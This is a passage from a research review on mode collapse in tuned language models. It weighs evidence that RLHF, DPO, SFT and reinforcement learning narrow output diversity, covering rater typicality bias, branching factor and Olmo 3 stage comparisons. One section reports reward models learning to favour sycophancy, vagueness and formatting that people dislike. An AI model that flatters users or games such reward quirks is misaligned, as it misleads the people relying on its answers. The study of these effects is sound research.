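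The optimum depends only on the reward, so the tuned model is the same whether the term α log π₀(y) reflects bias or merit. Training shifts the model further toward typical good answers only if they earn a higher reward than less typical good answers. If raters only penalise garbled text, α will be positive across all pairs, but two good jokes will receive equal rewards however typical each one is, and training will not sharpen the choice between them. The HelpSteer test does not distinguish this case from one in which raters also favour typical text among good answers, because two responses can match on correctness when both are poor.

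Evidence from creative writing, where many answers may be equally good, is less favourable to the hypothesis. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared novelty scores from a language-model judge with people's choices between pieces of writing. A one-point increase in novelty score was associated with 1.88 times the odds that an expert would prefer the text (p = 0.014). In a separate sample of 450 crowdsourced comparisons, the factor was 1.24, just short of conventional significance (p = 0.054). The judge may have given higher novelty scores to better writing, and novelty is not the same as low probability. Still, these results give no sign that readers prefer conventional creative writing, and the expert results suggest the opposite.

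### Four preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on four datasets of paired responses. One of them, TL;DR, consists of summaries, while the others cover a wider range of requests. The researchers drew 2,500 pairs from each dataset and recorded how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. If probability and preference were unrelated, this would happen half the time.

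| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Agreement, lowest to highest of five base models |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| Skywork | A mixture of sources | 58.8% to 61.7% |

The manuscript reports agreement 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but its chart shows 1.6 to 11.7 points. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest result is consistent with chance. The datasets also overlap, because Skywork includes material from HelpSteer2.

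GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so mere exposure and the other human tendencies cannot directly explain the result there. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that language models acting as judges give predictable text higher scores than people do. Training on such judgements may produce the same narrowing, but the cause would be the judging model's bias toward predictable text rather than human psychology.

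This test also doesn't control for quality or correctness. Preference datasets often pair responses from models of different strength, and a better-trained model may write text that is both better and easier to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories, and scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. The trained checkpoints' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base checkpoint's for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. If raters preferred the trained models' responses for any reason, base models would tend to predict the preferred responses better.

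### Why the estimate does not give the exponent

The HelpSteer estimate of α = 0.57 comes from a regression on the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the typicality term for a response of L tokens is α log π₀(y)/L, and the power becomes 1 + α/(βL). With β = 0.1 and responses of 100 tokens, the power is 1.06. Without dividing by L, it would be 6.7, enough to make most models nearly deterministic. If each answer in the four-answer example were a single 100-token response, a power of 1.06 would raise the top-answer share only from 0.40 to 0.41.

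The effect could still be large, because the probabilities of long responses can differ enormously. In the matched pairs, one standard deviation of typicality multiplied the odds that raters preferred a response by 1.42. At β = 0.1 the optimum raises this factor to the tenth power, so the tuned model's odds of giving the more typical of two such responses rather than the other would be multiplied by about 33. When responses differ in length, no single power describes the change. The HelpSteer estimate therefore gives the direction in which tuning pushes the model, but not how far the model's answers should narrow.

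### Removing the bias from the ratings

To test directly whether the bias is a major cause of mode collapse, researchers could estimate the typicality term, subtract it from the reward, and tune two models with the same β, one on the corrected reward and one on the original. If it is, samples from the first model should agree with each other much less often than samples from the second. No published study appears to have done this.

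The nearest experiment concerns formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained several reward models on a deliberately biased dataset built from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. The standard model preferred responses with bold text 89% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting the biased examples reduced the preference but substantially worsened the model's performance on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Two methods that separate format from content brought the preference close to 50%.

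Removing a bias can also remove a legitimate preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments that weakened the link between reward and length. The corrected reward models were less accurate overall, and they failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Subtracting typicality might similarly remove raters' valid objections to incoherent text. A more varied model would therefore be convincing evidence only if its answers remained as good.

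Without such an experiment, ordinary preference tuning provides an indirect check. If raters have a typicality bias, tuning on their preferences should make a model's text more probable under a base model. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's two families, almost all of the drop in surprise came with SFT. Compared with the base checkpoint's stories, OLMo-2's were 9.2% less surprising after SFT and 7.0% less after DPO, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less after SFT and 24.0% less after DPO. DPO did change the writing, since the stories became more probable under each family's fully trained model at that stage, but they did not become more typical by the standard of an unrelated base model.

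The researchers also tested whether the models had come to prefer predictable writing. They showed each checkpoint 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and measured the probability that it would name each story as better. In the central estimates, no trained checkpoint's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although with only ten writing prompts, the data allow growth of up to about five points for the most dissimilar pairs. Neither result looks like the effect of a strong typicality bias, but a stated judgement is not the reward that DPO optimises, and average surprise does not measure variety between samples.

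Tuned models also produce "slop", which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes as phrases and character names that are orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text. The hypothesis could still be true, because sharpening could turn a name that the base model produced 1% of the time into one that the tuned model produces nearly every time. If so, that name must have been among the base model's most likely names, which researchers could check.

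### Learned biases of reward models

Reward models can push all responses in one direction even when human raters have no such preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. For 100 pairs of responses per feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority of three human judgements.

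The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people generally slightly disliked the features the reward model favored. Structure was an exception, since people often preferred it too.

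The researchers traced these preferences to imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model can learn such a tendency as a general rule. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result for length, in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew in the preference data.

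These biases can make responses converge even if raters don't prefer typical text, but they explain some kinds of convergence better than others. Rewarding lists makes responses similar in format, but not necessarily in what they recommend. Vague responses can differ less because they avoid a definite answer. Sycophancy can determine the answer itself, so that someone who knows the user's opinion can predict the response without knowing anything about the base model.

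Some reward models favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how much more probable a response is under one model than on average across a range of models, and correlates this difference with the reward. Subtracting the average largely removes a general preference for typical text and leaves the preference for one model's style. The favoured model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are heavily represented in popular preference datasets, so reward models may have learned to recognise their style.

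A reward model may also acquire a typicality term from the pretrained language model it is usually built on, rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The researchers traced these differences to the log-probabilities of the underlying models, and reproduced them by training reward models on different bases while keeping the source and quantity of preference data constant. If log-probabilities pass into the reward in this way, the effective α is larger than the raters' own α, and better raters would not remove the difference. This cannot explain the HelpSteer result, because that regression used the ratings directly, without a reward model.

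### Raters who disagree

Averaging ratings can favour a conventional answer even if few raters like it best. Suppose raters compare three endings for a story. Forty percent rank the tragic ending first, the conventional one second and the comic one last. Another 40% rank the comic ending first, the conventional one second and the tragic one last. The remaining 20% rank the conventional ending first and are evenly split between the other two.

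The conventional ending beats the tragic one in 60% of pairwise comparisons, because the comic group and the remaining raters all prefer it, and it beats the comic one equally often. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore gives it a reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than each of the others. If the three endings start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the tuned model produces the conventional ending about 97% of the time, although only 20% of raters rank it first.

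This is an instance of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that a reward model fitted to people with different criteria implicitly follows this rule. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that KL-penalised training also amplifies the majority's preference when groups of raters conflict.

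Compromise answers may well be more typical than the answers they beat, so averaging could produce a positive α in pooled ratings even if no individual prefers typical text for its own sake. Ratings linked to individual raters could separate the two explanations, because typicality bias should make each person's own choices lean toward the more probable text, while averaging should produce that lean mainly after pooling.

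### Narrowing without human ratings

Training can narrow the range of a model's answers even when it doesn't use comparisons between responses. Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in tendency toward too much or too little agreement among a model's answers, but that training on a limited set of examples can produce either.

RLVR can also favour responses that were already common. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that among correct responses, those with a higher probability under the base model are more likely to gain probability. This is mainly because a correct response can be rewarded only if it is sampled during training. If training draws eight responses to a prompt, a response with probability 0.4 will appear at least once 98% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 only 8% of the time.

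The amount of narrowing depends on the reward. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models trained without SFT or DPO retained an average of 99% of the base model's diversity after reinforcement learning on instruction-following, and 88% after reinforcement learning on code. The finished models, which also went through SFT and DPO, were less diverse on average across the 15 tasks. Narrowing can therefore occur without human ratings, but they may contribute to the larger loss in the finished models, along with SFT and the other effects of preference tuning.

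## Models compared before and after tuning

In 2022 a researcher writing as janus noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, gave much the same reply each time it was asked certain questions. The company's older base model, davinci, answered those questions in many different ways. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no one answer to this question, and it gave many tokens in such replies a probability above 99%. It also strongly favoured certain numbers when asked for random ones. Janus called the pattern mode collapse, a term from research on an earlier type of generative model, and attributed it to RLHF.

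Janus argued that tuning did more than lowering a base model's temperature, which also makes samples more alike. Raising the tuned model's temperature to 1.4 hardly changed its replies, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they became usefully varied. When janus changed a few words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the new text often ended with almost the same sentence.

However, text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to OpenAI's documentation from late November 2022, it was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus published a correction. Many readers had also assumed that the model was trained with RLHF, perhaps because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for it and for the models in its paper on RLHF. Commenters added that davinci was probably the wrong baseline, since text-davinci-002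 seemed to come from a later base model, code-davinci-002.

In early 2023, other researchers compared that later base model with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models', and text-davinci-002 collapsed most clearly. In one of janus's examples, the narrator of a story kept walking out. The older davinci also had him leave in six of ten completions, although the researchers sampled at temperature 0.3, which narrows any model's output. They concluded that there was no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning.

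Four prompts are too few to settle that, and the entropy of a single token can miss convergence over a whole text. Janus relayed an anecdote about an OpenAI model that researchers trained too hard to write positive text. Its stories all ended up at a wedding party. Such stories can reach the same ending in many different ways, so each next word can still be quite uncertain.

The correction showed that nobody can reliably infer a model's training method from its outputs. It did not rule out human ratings as a cause of the lost variety. Text-davinci-002 had learned by imitation, but raters had chosen which samples it imitated, so their preferences could have shaped its answers without reinforcement learning. To attribute a loss of variety to one method, researchers need to compare models that share a starting point and differ in a known training step.

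### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made this kind of comparison using LLaMA 7B, an open base model. They trained it with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They then trained the SFT model with RLHF, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

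The comparison also included best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This method uses the same reward as RLHF but leaves the SFT model unchanged, so it helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the training.

The researchers measured variety within one input by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries from the RLHF model were much less varied than those from the SFT model in both word sequences and embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The pattern was the same across several sizes of OPT, another open model family. Both models in each comparison had gone through SFT, so the loss of variety came from the RLHF step.

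To measure variety across inputs, Kirk and colleagues took one summary of each post and compared the summaries with one another. RLHF again gave less variety on some measures, but the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16 summaries were at least about as varied as SFT summaries in wording and embedding distance, so selecting for high reward does not by itself explain the drop. They interpret the drop as a tendency of the RLHF model to write in a similar style whatever the post. An outsider with a record of summaries of other posts could learn such a style, but a difference this small would not help much in guessing what a new summary contains.

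The finding applies to summaries, though it is often quoted as if it covered chat assistants in general. In initial tests on models tuned to follow instructions, the same researchers saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected their measures worked poorly on long outputs and that the greater length of RLHF responses confused the comparison. Later results are also mixed. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found lower average diversity in finished Olmo 3 models across 15 tasks, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost no change in the number of distinct chat responses after reinforcement learning.

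Kirk and colleagues trained further models with a KL penalty coefficient β between 0.01 and 1, and found that a higher penalty *reduced* the variety of summaries of the same post. This was unexpected because, in the closed-form optimum, a large β keeps the tuned model close to its SFT starting point, which was the more varied of the two models. Training that stopped well short of the optimum could explain the discrepancy, but they did not test this.

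Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked at variety across prompts in 4,374 stories by three tuned OpenAI models. Each model wrote one story for each of 1,458 combinations of requested author, audience, type of story and prompt wording. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used the same themes and names, such as Amara, whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton suspects too much alignment, a common term for SFT and preference tuning together. But the study includes no base model, and text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF, was less repetitive. The topic-detection software found no coherent topic in most stories by the two older models, which could mean the stories were more varied or less well written.

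A model that repeats itself heavily can still be hard to predict. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90% were the same 25 jokes. If those 25 were about equally common, someone who always guessed the same joke would be right only about 4% of the time.

### Simulated populations and survey answers

Another group of studies compares models with human populations. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes two ways to make a single model simulate many people. Researchers can raise the temperature, or put a different context, such as demographic details, before the question for each simulated person.

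In research published in 2025, Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu used both techniques on ten open models. The models matched words with colours and judged how similar pairs of concepts were, two tasks with rich human data. The researchers compared unaligned models with models trained by RLHF or by a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback, and concluded that alignment reduces conceptual diversity.

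Diversity between simulated people is different from variation between repeated samples from one person. Suppose ten simulated people each associate a word with a different colour and never change their minds. Each person's repeated answers always match, so their agreement rate is 1, even though no two people give the same answer. If tuning made all ten choose blue, the population would lose all its variety, but each person's agreement rate would still be 1.

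Answering survey questions with fixed options is closer to predicting a choice. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues studied whether language models reflect the opinions of human populations. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups that study with Murthy's and summarises their findings as showing that models may not reflect the diversity of entire populations.

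A model can match a population poorly even if its answers haven't narrowed. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree. The table compares three models' answers to the same question.

| Model's answers | Difference from the population | Agreement rate | Success of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% agree, 40% disagree | 0 points | 0.52 | 60% |
| 40% agree, 60% disagree | 20 points | 0.52 | 60% |
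| Always agree | 40 points | 1.00 | 100% |

A model that reverses the population's answer proportions misrepresents the population, but its answers vary exactly as much as those of a model that matches it. A model's distance from public opinion therefore does not show whether tuning made its survey answers easier to guess. Researchers need to compare its answer probabilities before and after tuning.

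OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF in its 2023 technical report. After RLHF, the model's probabilities on test questions were more concentrated and a poorer guide to whether its answers were correct. Its answers were more consistent but not correspondingly more accurate.

### The branching factor

Most of these studies compare finished outputs. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) instead measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average as it writes. The study appeared in the journal TMLR in 2026, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on this research.

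Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the whole response in nats and N is its length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a branching factor of 3, and a model that never varied would have a factor of 1.

Nobody can list every possible response, so the researchers estimated H from 50 samples per prompt. At each step they sampled at temperature 1 from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. For short responses, they calculated the entropy of the next token at every step and averaged it along the response. For long responses, they averaged −log p over the tokens the model produced, which needs less computation and, as the response grows, approaches the same value. They then averaged over the samples and took the exponential.

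Limited sampling misses rare continuations, so the estimates are lower bounds. They also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so Yang and colleagues compare base and tuned models from the same family, which use the same tokens.

In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, alignment made the branching factor, or the number of plausible next tokens, about two to five times smaller. The drop was steepest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and prompts made of random characters. Alignment generally had more effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

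The branching factor usually fell as a response grew longer in base models too, even when the prompt was a random string. To test whether the model's own earlier text was responsible, the researchers replaced it with random tokens partway through and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. Much of a model's certainty late in a response therefore comes from the text already written, while tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

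A low branching factor can also make accuracy less sensitive to sampling settings. Yang and colleagues tested models on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at temperature 0.6 with unlikely tokens excluded and at temperature 1 with no exclusions.

| Model | Accuracy with cautious sampling | Accuracy with free sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
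| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

Tuning almost removed the loss in the larger model but only reduced it from 17 points to 12.5 in the smaller one, so tuned models are not always robust to the choice of settings.

### What the branching factor leaves out

Like token entropy, the branching factor includes choices of wording that don't affect the answer. Over a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 1.2 is equivalent to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, equally likely texts, all of which might recommend the same thing.

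The branching factor also averages over positions, although the decision may depend on only one of them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions over two-token texts, both with a branching factor of 2. In the first, each token is equally likely to be either of two options. In the second, the first token is equally likely to be any of four options and determines the second token. If the first token is the answer, the best guess is right half the time under the first distribution and a quarter of the time under the second.

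Their exam results also show that the branching factor does not always track the consistency of answers. At temperature 0.6, tuning barely changed Llama-3-70B's branching factor, from 1.31 to 1.28, but the standard deviation of its accuracy, scored on single answers, fell from 27.8 to 16.4. Two reasoning models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both had a branching factor of 1.23, but their standard deviations were 27.1 and 14.3 respectively. Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this spread. That holds when they compare models of similar size, but the branching factor alone is a weak guide to how consistently a given model will answer.

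### Giving a base model an assistant's opening

Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mostly steers a model toward kinds of text that the base model could already write with high certainty. An opening such as "Sure" may be enough to lead the model into such text, so training may not need to change much of what comes afterward.

One experiment tested the idea with a technique called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response. Whenever the probability of its most likely next token was low, the much smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word, and the base model continued from there. Because the tuned model was smaller, any narrowing was unlikely to come from greater ability. Most of the nudges came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then fell, as it does after alignment.

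This supports the idea that certainty is partly latent in the base model, but the helper could supply words at any point, and it did so where the base model was least certain. A cleaner test would give the base model a few standard opening words and have it generate the rest without help.

Even if such a test succeeded, it would not show that the base model and the tuned model choose the same answer. Both could begin with "Sure" and then, with near-certainty, each give a different recommendation. An outsider who can run only the base model would need to know how often the two agree, and the branching factor doesn't measure that.

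The opening words matter partly because a base model may treat a question as the start of a quiz, an interview or a forum thread. An assistant-style opening removes much of that uncertainty without necessarily changing how the model chooses among possible answers. SFT could have a similar effect. Where Yang and colleagues had intermediate checkpoints, both SFT and preference tuning lowered the branching factor. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates the two steps and finds that they affect next-token variety and whole-output variety differently.

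### How much of the lost variety was error

Some of a base model's variety comes from broken code, incoherent stories and replies that don't address the question. Removing these outputs makes samples more alike, but few users would want them. Shypula and colleagues therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts differences in meaning only among outputs of acceptable quality.

Researchers tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with various kinds of tuning on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described the form of the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on all the tests. Running the programs let the researchers assess validity and equivalence without embeddings or a language model's judgement.

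Preference-tuned models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning, often scored lower than base and SFT models on diversity measures that ignored quality. They scored higher on effective semantic diversity, which accounts for quality, because they produced many more valid programs. Those valid programs were less diverse than the valid programs from the base and SFT models.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs; 10 of them run, and each does something different. A tuned model also writes 100, and 80 run, but those 80 do only 40 different things between them. The tuned model has produced four times as many distinct working programs, even though a larger share of its working programs are repeats.

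The comparison also depends on how variety is scored. In one version, Shypula and colleagues compare programs in pairs and count a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and a broken one otherwise would score about 0.5, even though it has produced only one working program, so the score doesn't purely measure variety among good outputs.

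The researchers found a similar advantage for preference-tuned models on 100 creative writing prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge both the quality of the stories and how much they overlapped. This evidence is weaker because language-model judges can favour predictable text more than people do, which could inflate the tuned models' quality scores and therefore their effective diversity.

Someone trying to guess the next output has a different concern from a user who wants many good ideas. Broken outputs make guessing harder just as good alternatives do, so removing them makes the model more predictable. Shypula and colleagues' objection changes only the explanation for that predictability, because increased agreement doesn't show that the model has dropped any acceptable answer.

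Researchers can separate the two effects if they know which answers are acceptable. Suppose a base model gives acceptable answer A 36% of the time, acceptable answer B 24% of the time, and a different useless reply each remaining time. Its agreement rate is about 0.19. If tuning removed only the useless replies, A and B would rise to 60% and 40%, and the agreement rate would rise to 0.52. Only agreement above 0.52 would indicate that tuning had also shifted probability from B to A. Shypula and colleagues found this further narrowing among valid programs.

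Tuning can also combine alternatives within a single response. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett found that alignment gathers information into longer, more standardised responses. Lake and colleagues argue that this preserves useful behaviour of the base model. Their paper's title describes a move from "distributional" to "Overton" pluralism, that is, from giving different views in different samples to presenting the range of reasonable views in one response.

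Suppose a base model answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A tuned model might say "probably" every time. Its agreement rate would be 1, compared with 0.68 for the base model, but its answer would still express uncertainty. A response that sets out two opposing views can also be nearly identical in every sample and still include both.

This works only if the format allows a qualified answer. If the model must choose between "yes" and "no", it can't answer "probably", and an outsider needs to know how often it picks each. The model might keep the base model's 80–20 split or answer "yes" every time, and the outsider can't tell which from its consistent "probably" in open conversation.

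## Which training stage narrows the answers

Researchers have blamed different stages of post-training for the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Max Peeperkorn and colleagues in which DPO caused the steepest drop in variety among stories. They also cite research by Xingyu Dang and colleagues on reasoning problems, in which SFT improved the first attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, any of which could explain the disagreement.

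### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct branches (one per training stage), and six RL-Zero models, which went through reinforcement learning alone. They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, ranging from news summaries and code to stories and contested topics. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only the final answers.

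The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow, but nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during SFT, while a substantial part of Instruct's happened during DPO. By the Vendi score, sixteen answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and sixteen from either finished model were equivalent to about 1.8.

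The researchers sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so using the same settings for every model slightly understates the loss of diversity.

### Training data and the order of the stages

Both branches use the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone cannot explain why they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning and answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, with the reasoning removed.

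The number of source models a student imitates could affect how often its answers agree. Suppose each source model always repeats a single answer to a question, and no two source models give the same one. A student that perfectly imitates one of them has an agreement rate of 1. If it imitates two equally often, the rate is 0.5, and with five it is 0.2. Two source models with similar training may give the same answer, and then the second adds no variety.

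Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already finished SFT, which seriously confounds the comparison. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored 24 percentage points. Nobody trained the base model on Instruct's data alone, so the data's effect on a model whose answers haven't already narrowed is unknown.

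The second round is still good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model. But the researchers acknowledge that the regained variety could come from the broader sources, the missing reasoning, new kinds of examples such as function calls, or simply from retraining a collapsed model. They nevertheless conclude that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply a model loses diversity, though not how much remains at the end. The comparison supports only their weaker claim that the stage at which diversity is lost "co-varies" with the data. Isolating the effect of the number of sources would require training the same base model on datasets that match in size, topic and format and differ only in how many models wrote the answers.

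The DPO data differed as well. Both branches drew on the same pool of prompts, but Instruct's pairs contained no reasoning and included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Even so, results within the Instruct branch suggest that the effect of DPO depends on how much variety SFT has left:

| Task | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Share of remaining diversity that DPO removed |
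|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | −9 | −63 | 69% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −20 | −53 | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −8 | −48 | 52% |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −65 | −11 | 31% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −73 | −4 | 15% |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | −61 | −2 | 5% |

These rows come from a single DPO run, so differences between the two branches' preference data cannot explain the pattern. The pattern does not hold on every task, since DPO increased diversity by 21 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Overall, though, SFT and DPO seem to reduce diversity toward a similar lower limit, and whichever stage reaches it first appears to cause most of the loss.

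Karouzos and colleagues suggest that if a model's answers already resemble one another, the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are probably both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to learn from. They did not test this, and DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset whose responses may not resemble the model's own.

Instruct's 23-point loss at DPO is the clearest evidence in the study that preference tuning narrows answers. Think's 4-point loss is weaker evidence that DPO is harmless, because SFT had left much less variety for DPO to remove.

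### Answers without the written reasoning

Writing out the reasoning first could by itself make the Think models' answers converge, because careful reasoning tends to reach the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each response, which made the model answer without reasoning first. They report that variety did not return on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

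Their figures support this on 12 of the 15 tasks. Among these, embedding distance rose most for stories, from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. On four tasks the distance fell. The three summarization tasks are evidence against the conclusion. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini chose the model's summary over a reference summary.

| Summaries | Distance, base model | Distance, Think | Distance, Think without reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate, Think without reasoning |
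|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

On TL;DR, nearly all the lost variety came back, but the summaries were much worse. Part of the increase may therefore come from bad writing, and the researchers did not measure variety among the good summaries alone. The intervention also put the models in a situation they had not been trained for.

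Embedding distance can also miss a change in the final answer. On GSM8K, it was 0.05 both with and without reasoning, but the success rate of a single answer fell from 93% with reasoning to 75% without it. Without reasoning, at least one of the sixteen samples was correct on 94% of the problems, so on about 19% of the problems the single answer was wrong although another sample was right. With reasoning, that figure is at most 4%. The samples must have disagreed more often about the final number when reasoning was suppressed, but two solutions that differ in one number have nearly the same embedding. Suppressing the reasoning did restore some variety in the final numbers, but most of the added variety was wrong answers.

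### Removed errors and real narrowing

Like Shypula and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues asked how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable results, they measured embedding distance both among all samples and among only the correct ones. They counted any drop among the correct samples as real narrowing.

They report that real narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints such as a required format. The share is 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the short programming problems of MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

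These percentages are rough. Using the same paper's averages for the finished Think model, dividing the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers gives about 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The comparison also covers only prompts with at least two correct samples. A base model that often fails will meet this condition mainly on easier prompts, so the two models' correct answers may come from different sets of prompts. The ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the simpler calculation also puts IFEval first and HumanEval last.

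Contested topics have no correct answers to filter by, so the researchers used the contradiction classifier described earlier. Its score is 0 if all responses imply one another, 1 if they are neutral on average, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. Embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 in both branches. The Think model's claims therefore still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's claims had also begun to converge.

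The scores are close together, and the method pulls them toward 1. It compares sentences by their place in each response, first with first and second with second, so two responses that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated. To find out whether the Think model changes its position between samples, researchers would need to extract and compare the positions stated in the responses.

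### The evidence that DPO is the cause

Liu argues that DPO, not SFT, is the main cause of the narrowing. The evidence comes from two model families with public checkpoints, tested on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA. Liu drew ten responses per question and grouped those that shared enough pairs of characters.

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Questions | Average groups among ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
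| Mistral-7B, base | 0% | 0 | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 3 | 8.63 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0% | 0 | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 0% | 0 | 9.02 |
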